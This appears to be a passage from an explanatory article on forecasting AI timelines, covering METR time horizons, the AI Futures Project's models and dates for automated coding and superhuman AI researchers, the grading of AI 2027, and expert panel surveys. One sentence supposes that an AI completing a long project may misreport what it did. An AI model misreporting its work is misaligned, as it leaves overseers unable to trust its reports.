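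The same problem came up with Anthropic's larger Mythos models. dprkay found that scores on Anthropic's internal index rose by 34.8 points a year on a trend line through only recent Opus models, compared with 27 to 29 for Mythos models. The two slopes can't both last, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. dprkay suspects that Opus was partly catching up by learning from Mythos. A forecaster should compare each model with its predecessor of similar size, or of similar price if the company keeps the size secret, and treat a new larger tier as a possible one-time jump.

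METR doesn't measure every model, and it tends to prioritize evaluations that bear on risks from autonomous AI. When it skips a model, the next one it measures looks like a bigger leap. If horizons go from 8 to 11 to 16 hours at two-month intervals and nobody measures the middle model, the chart shows a sudden doubling even though the pace was steady. Forecasters can correct for this by dividing the growth by the time elapsed. They can also fill the gap with a converted index score if they give it a wide margin of error. A verbal assessment, such as METR's "substantial step above Fable 5.1" for Mythos 5.2, gives only the direction of the change.

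Dramatic results also reach more people. On February 25, 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* said the mood around METR's chart had gone from feverish to panicked. Six days later, METR lowered its figure for Opus 4.6. People who get their evidence from the news will hear about Opus 4.6 more often than about GPT-5.3-Codex. To avoid overreacting, they can write down before each release what the trend predicts and what result would change their minds. Cotra saw her mistake quickly because she had published her numbers and percentiles in advance.

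### When a large revision is justified

A surprise deserves more weight if the measurement is precise. METR's interval for o3 was 1.4 doublings wide, which implies a standard error of less than 0.4 doublings. Under the same assumption about how much models vary, a forecaster should attribute about 65% of a surprise measured with that precision to the model rather than to measurement error, compared with 24% for Opus 4.6. Better long tasks would make measurements more precise and each new release more informative.

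One release can also refute a forecast, as Opus 4.6 did when it reliably completed several eight-hour software tasks. Whatever its exact horizon, anyone who had said that no AI would complete such a task before 2028 was wrong. And a release can reveal a new method of improving models that other companies can copy, as o1-preview did for reasoning in 2024. The growth rate may then change, so a forecaster has reason to move distant dates by much more than the model's lead over the trend. A single high score can't reveal a new method, so a forecaster should check for one in the company's technical description.

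Several surprises in the same direction are much stronger evidence than one. In the post where he reversed his earlier caution, ryan_greenblatt says that Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both exceeded his expectations, which by itself would not have changed his mind much. Then Opus 4.6 exceeded his raised expectations. He also used his own scaffold to run agents on two very large software projects, and judged that they had done 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code quality was low.

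Those projects showed him that he had underestimated how much longer horizons are on software that is easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. He had expected them to be about four times as long, and now estimated a factor of about 20. An agent can keep testing and repairing such software, so its mistakes rarely ruin the result. This justified a large revision for that kind of work, but it is weaker evidence about research that depends on judgment, where he still found agents weak and thought they were improving more slowly.

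A large revision can rest on evidence other than a release. Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast to 2027 the day after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, but they cited METR's estimate of the pace of progress inside the company as their reason.

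## How are trends turned into dates for automated coding, and how have the dates held up?

Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding moved from 2027 to 2029 during 2025, and was back to 2027 by August 2026. His group, the AI Futures Project, publishes its forecasting model and its reasons for most changes, so outsiders can check how much the date moved because of new AI models and how much because of new assumptions.

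### The milestones

The group's coding milestone is the Automated Coder (AC). It is reached when the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. This definition compares AI alone with people alone, so a company could have an AC and still employ programmers if the two work better together.

The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is defined by a similar test for research. A company with a SAR would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Besides programming, research requires choosing which ideas to pursue, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The group calls this skill research taste, and a SAR's taste matches that of the top human researcher.

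A third milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), extends beyond AI research to virtually all cognitive tasks. Since August 2026, the group has based its dates for all three on the assumption that companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

### From a time horizon to a date

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from December 2025, starts with METR's time horizons and gets to an AC date in five steps:

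1. The forecaster guesses what time horizon an AC would need, at 80% success. Kokotajlo's guess was three years of human work.
2. The model converts that horizon into effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better methods. If a new method gives the same ability for a tenth of the computing power, effective compute has risen tenfold.
3. The model projects effective compute from the expected growth in computing power and research staff.
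4. It adds the help that AI gives to research. As AI takes over more coding, researchers can test more ideas, methods improve faster, and the next model arrives sooner.
5. AC arrives when effective compute reaches the required level. The model repeats the calculation with different values for each uncertain quantity, which gives a range of dates.

Forecasts based on effective compute, which combines computing power with better methods, let the growth rate of time horizons change when either input grows faster or slower. Suppose computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and better methods multiply its effect by five, so effective compute grows 13-fold. If time horizons double every four months at that pace, each doubling requires 2.35 times as much effective compute. If growth in computing power then drops to 1.25-fold a year, a doubling takes 5.6 months. But if AI also makes methods improve twice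 as fast, they contribute a factor of 25 a year instead of five, and a doubling takes three months.

Faster coding helps less and less, because researchers also need computing power to run their experiments. After AC, most of the further speed-up in the model comes from better research taste, which gets more out of each experiment.

### One year or three?

In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. We can estimate the effect without the full model. Claude Mythos Preview, released that month, had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, according to a measurement that METR published in May. If a working year is 2,000 hours, reaching one year takes log₂(2,000/3.1), or 9.3 doublings, and reaching three years takes another 1.6. The table uses Kokotajlo's revised doubling time of four months for the first doubling:

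| Each doubling takes | AC needs one year | AC needs three years | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | May 2028 | July 2028 | 2 months |
| The same time | May 2029 | November 2029 | 6 months |
| 10% more time than the last | January 2031 | May 2032 | 16 months |

The shape of the curve affects the AC date more than the required horizon does. With a one-year requirement, AC arrives 32 months later in the bottom row than in the top row.

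Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) name two huge weaknesses of the method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder (AC), and forecasters disagree strongly about whether the horizon will double faster over time. Thomas Kwa of METR found that the single parameter controlling this change in doubling speed could move the model's AC date from 2028 to 2049.

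### Would any horizon be long enough?

Lifland and his co-authors aren't sure that any finite horizon corresponds to AC, partly because an AI has different horizons for different kinds of software work. Redwood Research found that 50% horizons are about 20 times as long on easily checked software as on METR's tasks. On randomly selected tasks inside AI companies, they seem to be only a third to a half as long as on METR's tasks.

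The longest of these horizons is therefore 40 to 60 times the shortest, a gap of more than five doublings. At METR's latest pace, an AI would reach a one-year horizon on easily checked software about 20 months before it did so on ordinary company work. A software engineer's job includes both. (Naam found a much larger gap for company work, but he compared horizons at 80% success.)

Another reason is that a company may need people for something other than finishing tasks. Brendan Halstead, one of the model's authors, thinks it plausible that "epistemics and alignment" will hold back AC more than narrow technical skill will. If an AI can do a year-long project but may misreport what it did, the company still needs engineers who can find out, even if the AI's horizon gets longer.

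The model partly addresses this by building in the expectation that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, at which point its horizon would be infinite. If the curve reaches infinity on a certain date, that is the latest date for AC, even if no finite horizon is enough. But the forecast then depends entirely on how fast the curve bends upward, which is the least clear part of the data.

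### Extrapolating uplift

The group's favorite alternative is the coding uplift of software engineers at leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the group extrapolates uplift minus one. By this measure, going from 1.1 to 1.2 doubles AI's contribution.

The simplest version needs three numbers. In August, Kokotajlo's medians were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at AC. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts AC in May 2028. Changing one number at a time gives these dates:

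| Assumption | AC arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Current uplift is 4 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift is 1.04 | April 2030 |
| Uplift minus one doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| AC needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

The definition of AC matters less here. Replacing 20 with 32, the full model's median for uplift at AC, adds only four months.

Today's uplift is harder to estimate. The figure of 4 is the average that Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from METR's follow-up trial, as roughly a lower bound. The trial probably understated the benefit. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, doubts the fourfold figure and cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who put the true gain in labor productivity at about 1.6 times.

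The doubling time comes mainly from Anthropic's surveys too. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one grew 12-fold, doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

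Some of the apparent growth in uplift could come from asking different people or averaging their answers differently. The 1.25 figure was a median among people selected for heavy use of Claude Code, while the 4 was a geometric mean from a later survey. Exaggeration by staff would not change the doubling time if they always inflated uplift minus one by the same factor.

### Extrapolating revenue

One advantage of revenue is that companies can measure it. The August model relates revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far, the leading company's annualized revenue (the latest month's revenue times 12) has grown tenfold for every 15 points gained on the index, or about a year's progress.

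The forecaster then guesses how much revenue that company would have when it reached AC. A comment under the AI Futures Project's April update suggests comparing it to the combined income of all software engineers. If that guess were 30 times today's revenue, the company would reach it in about a year and a half at tenfold annual growth, or in 1.9 years at sixfold. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the AI Futures Project expected a slowdown and used five- to sevenfold growth.

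Revenue can also rise without improvement in ability, for example if a company uses more of its computing power to serve customers or raises its profit margin. The authors adjusted for such effects by intuition.

All three methods gave similar AC dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident because he had guessed the parameters before working out the results. But the agreement is weaker support than three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the parameters each time and acknowledge that they may have leaned toward their existing views without noticing. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters. All three methods also use the same projection of effective compute, so an error there would shift all three dates together.

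The authors still disagree with each other. In Lifland and colleagues' August forecasts, each author gives dates by which AC has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived:

| | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The forecasts largely agree about how soon AC could come, but the dates by which they give it a 90% chance of arriving are 40 years apart. Lifland set his dates later than his model's to allow for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data. Halstead thought the model was overconfident and cut its 70% chance of AC by January 2030 to 60%.

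### A simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and Kwa wanted something easier to understand and less sensitive to time horizons. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents his version, which has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons at all. It directly predicts f, the share of AI research and development that AI can do:

f = 1 / (1 + exp(−v(ln E − ln E₀)))

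- E is the effective compute of the best AI.
- E₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the work.
- v controls how quickly more effective compute leads to more automation.

People do only the tasks that AI can't, so human labor on each remaining task rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f). That factor is 2 when AI does half the work and 100 when it does 99%. The extra labor improves methods faster, which raises E and therefore f. But progress gets harder as methods improve, and extra labor brings diminishing returns.

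Kwa's median date is 2032, after allowing for help from AI, slower growth in computing power and ideas that get harder to find. A simpler calculation that leaves out the help from AI gives a similar date. Kwa assumed that AI could do 25–50% of the work in January 2026, and that going from 50% to 73% would take between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. Using the middle of both ranges (37.5% and a factor of about 17), with effective compute growing 13-fold a year, AI reaches 99% in 5.7 years, in late 2031. The low end of the compute range gives about the start of 2029, and the high end gives 2034.

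Most of the differences from the AI Futures Model make Kwa's dates later. In his model, capabilities grow faster than exponentially only if the inputs do. AI's share of the work approaches 100% but never reaches it, and doing more of one task can't make up for a shortage of another. One difference makes his dates earlier, since unlimited computing power could produce unlimited progress in his model but not in the AI Futures Model.

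Kwa's 2032 date isn't directly comparable with an AC date, because his 99% figure covers research as well as coding. He concludes that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. But he built his model in about 15 hours and based its parameters on educated guesses, partly from other forecasters' models, so its agreement with those models isn't independent confirmation. He also doubts that anyone can test his model on earlier data, because AI did very little of the research before 2025.

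### Why the dates moved

The authors' median dates for automated coding changed as follows:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 | 2030 | |
| December 2025 | 2029 | Mid-2032 | Less help expected from AI before full automation |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on uplift and revenue |

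(Lifland's first date is for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than AC. Kokotajlo gave his first two dates in a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog.)

The delay in December came mostly from changes to the model. In the earlier version, AI sped up research considerably before it could automate all coding, and the authors decided that this was too optimistic. They say the new model changed their views more than new evidence about AI did.

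In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved a year and a half earlier, mainly because of public releases. The AI Futures Project cited METR's new set of tasks and its results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6. The measured growth led Kokotajlo to shorten his doubling time from 5.5 months to four. With about 11 doublings left, that brings the date forward by 16 months on a simple exponential. He also cut the required horizon to one year because of his judgment of one model, which brings the date forward by another six. Together these changes come to 22 months, slightly more than his median moved.

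The authors also noted the commercial success of coding agents. Claude Code reached $2.5 billion in annualized revenue within nine months of its release. They gave some weight to public and private statements by company researchers that automated research was coming soon.

By August, the evidence was more of a mix of public and private information. Revenue estimates and METR's measurements were public, and Anthropic had published its staff surveys, though outsiders couldn't check the answers. Kokotajlo also used a private estimate from Greenblatt, and Lifland adjusted his assumptions about research taste after seeing results from a study that was not yet published.

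### The forecast of November 2026

In August, Kokotajlo gave a SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, the new update reported that all its authors expected one in 2027. They also gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

Their biggest reason was METR's assessment that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the three, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

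The update then estimated when a SAR would arrive in several ways:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Keep only the model's simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on the share of tasks automated | Late 2027 |
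| Extend self-reported labor uplift | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date is also the most fragile. Fewer than 4% of simulations from Kokotajlo's version of the model match the speed-up. The matching simulations combine assumptions that produce unusually fast progress, and those assumptions could be wrong even if the speed-up is real. The authors looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the simulations to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the predicted date became later.

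The exercise depends on the estimate that AI accounts for a factor of about 1.7 in the speed-up. METR's central guess implies that other causes account for a factor of 1.2, which leaves about 1.7 for AI if the pace doubled. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of only 1.3. The same reasoning would then leave about 1.2 for AI, which would hardly justify so large a revision.

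Public releases contributed much less to this change than to April's. The METR assessment depends on unreleased models and redacted evidence. Anthropic published its automation figures, but they describe work inside the company. Someone who followed only public benchmarks could have concluded that progress was ahead of schedule, but not that AI was causing most of the speed-up.

Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to think that people had revised their forecasts too quickly (*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a main cause but did not rule out faster growth in computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power. In a model by Greenblatt that Tadepalli uses, doubling the growth of experimental computing power speeds up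 overall progress by a factor of 1.24 without any extra help from AI.

Tadepalli also calculates that if AI made researchers seven times faster, Anthropic should be willing to lose 98% of them to keep it. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up 40% of headcount to have the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, which by the same method implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. The speed-up compared with no AI at all is probably larger, since GPT-5.2 was already useful, but 1.3 is still very far from seven.

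In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under." He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one had arrived by the end of 2028. He thinks many people were belatedly accepting what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

### How AI 2027's predictions did

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a future in which AI automates coding around the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. They considered 2027 the most likely year for this, but their median dates were later. A forecast can peak in one year and still have a later median if it has a long tail of later possibilities.

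Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's numerical predictions with what happened and gave each one a pace, where 100% means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 50% means half as fast. They then grouped the predictions into categories and averaged those, which gave 58–66% depending on the kind of average. Their headline figure was about 65%.

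Averaging the individual predictions instead gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors considered this a worse indicator. A category with ten predictions counts ten times as much in this average as a category with one, even if the smaller category matters more.

Results on coding varied widely:

| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
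| METR's 80% time horizon | The path from a corrected version of the scenario's model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| METR's 80% time horizon | The path on the graph published with the scenario | 0.66 times the predicted pace |
| AI's speed-up of research | A substantial rise during 2025 | Far behind |

The SWE-bench score rose by only a fifth of the predicted amount. But the prediction may have been impossible to meet, because the highest possible score was about 84% if the 82 faulty tasks that OpenAI later found could not be solved. The time horizon prediction has two grades because the original graph contained an error. It was almost exactly right on the corrected path.

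For a forecast of this kind, the most important error is in predicting research uplift, because uplift drives most of the scenario's later acceleration. Lifland and Kokotajlo explain that they overestimated it from the start, and their revised estimate for the end of 2025 is about what they originally assumed for the beginning of the scenario. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that uplift was at only 17% of the predicted level, by the authors' own estimate, and that measures less directly related to real-world ability had raised the average to 65%. Kokotajlo replied that AI companies' revenue had since passed the scenario's prediction. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but it doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research.

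In July 2026 the authors raised the overall figure to about 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70–90%. The August range may differ from the February figure partly because the August grading left out the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench. That grading also separated uplift inside companies from uplift for the public.

The authors turn the grade into a date by stretching the scenario's timetable. AI 2027 appeared in April 2025, about 21 months before coding is automated in the story. Automation would take 32 months at 65% of that pace, until December 2027, or 28 months at 75%, until August 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo moved their version of this date to mid-2028 because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

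This method uses many kinds of evidence, but it assumes that real progress will stay behind the scenario by the same proportion. In February, AI's contribution to the pace of progress was the measure furthest behind the scenario, but by November the authors thought it was five months ahead. Either that contribution grew extraordinarily fast, or at least one of the estimates was badly wrong.

### Why the panels' dates are decades later

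The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a large panel about AI. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with very accurate records in forecasting tournaments, such as the top 2% of participants in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

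The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI here means AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labor. The median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

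These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which both groups gave an 80% chance. The experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40%, and since they gave a 25% conditional chance of AGI by 2039, their overall chance by then is about 20%. (Multiplying median answers is only approximate.)

Much of the gap between 2050 and an AC date in the late 2020s comes from differences in what is being forecast. An AC has to write software at one company, which can give it the tools it needs and tolerate its quirks. The panel's AI must also handle law, medicine, management and every other office job at a price that customers will pay. AGI also counts as having arrived only when more than half the panel agrees that it exists, which could take a while after a company builds it.

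The comparison with TED-AI removes most of this difference, because TED-AI also covers nearly all cognitive work and has to match top experts, a higher standard than the 90th percentile. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the panel's experts give the panel's milestone about a 20% chance by 2039. The panel's requirements about sale, price and agreement could explain a delay of some years, but probably not most of that gap. The AI Futures Project also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, a condition the panel's question doesn't include.

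Forecasters probably disagree most about what happens after AI can do AI research. In the AI Futures Model, a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) leads to an AI that matches top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks (TED-AI), as research continues to speed up. Tadepalli says that people with later dates usually dispute this step, because an AI may need data from other fields that it can't collect by writing code. METR's evidence from Anthropic concerns only AI research, so it can't settle the disagreement.

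Sarma and colleagues likewise conclude that definitions explain only some of the disagreement among forecasters. They found that people in the same organization, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. In surveys, rewording a question about the same milestone can also move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

The panel also predicted METR's longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026, a question that leaves less room for interpretation. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. The highest figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so AI had covered most of the predicted increase with more than seven months left in the year.

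The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 2030 from experts and 2028 from superforecasters for when models will reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. METR's trend line for the 50% horizon was at about 44 hours in late November. If the 80% horizon is still a little less than a fifth of the 50% horizon, as it was for Mythos Preview, the best models already have an 80% horizon of about eight hours. The experts' forecast for coding seems to have been several years too late, which is a reason to expect coding to be automated earlier than they think. This is weaker evidence against their date for AGI, because most of the work included in the definition of AGI is nothing like METR's tasks.
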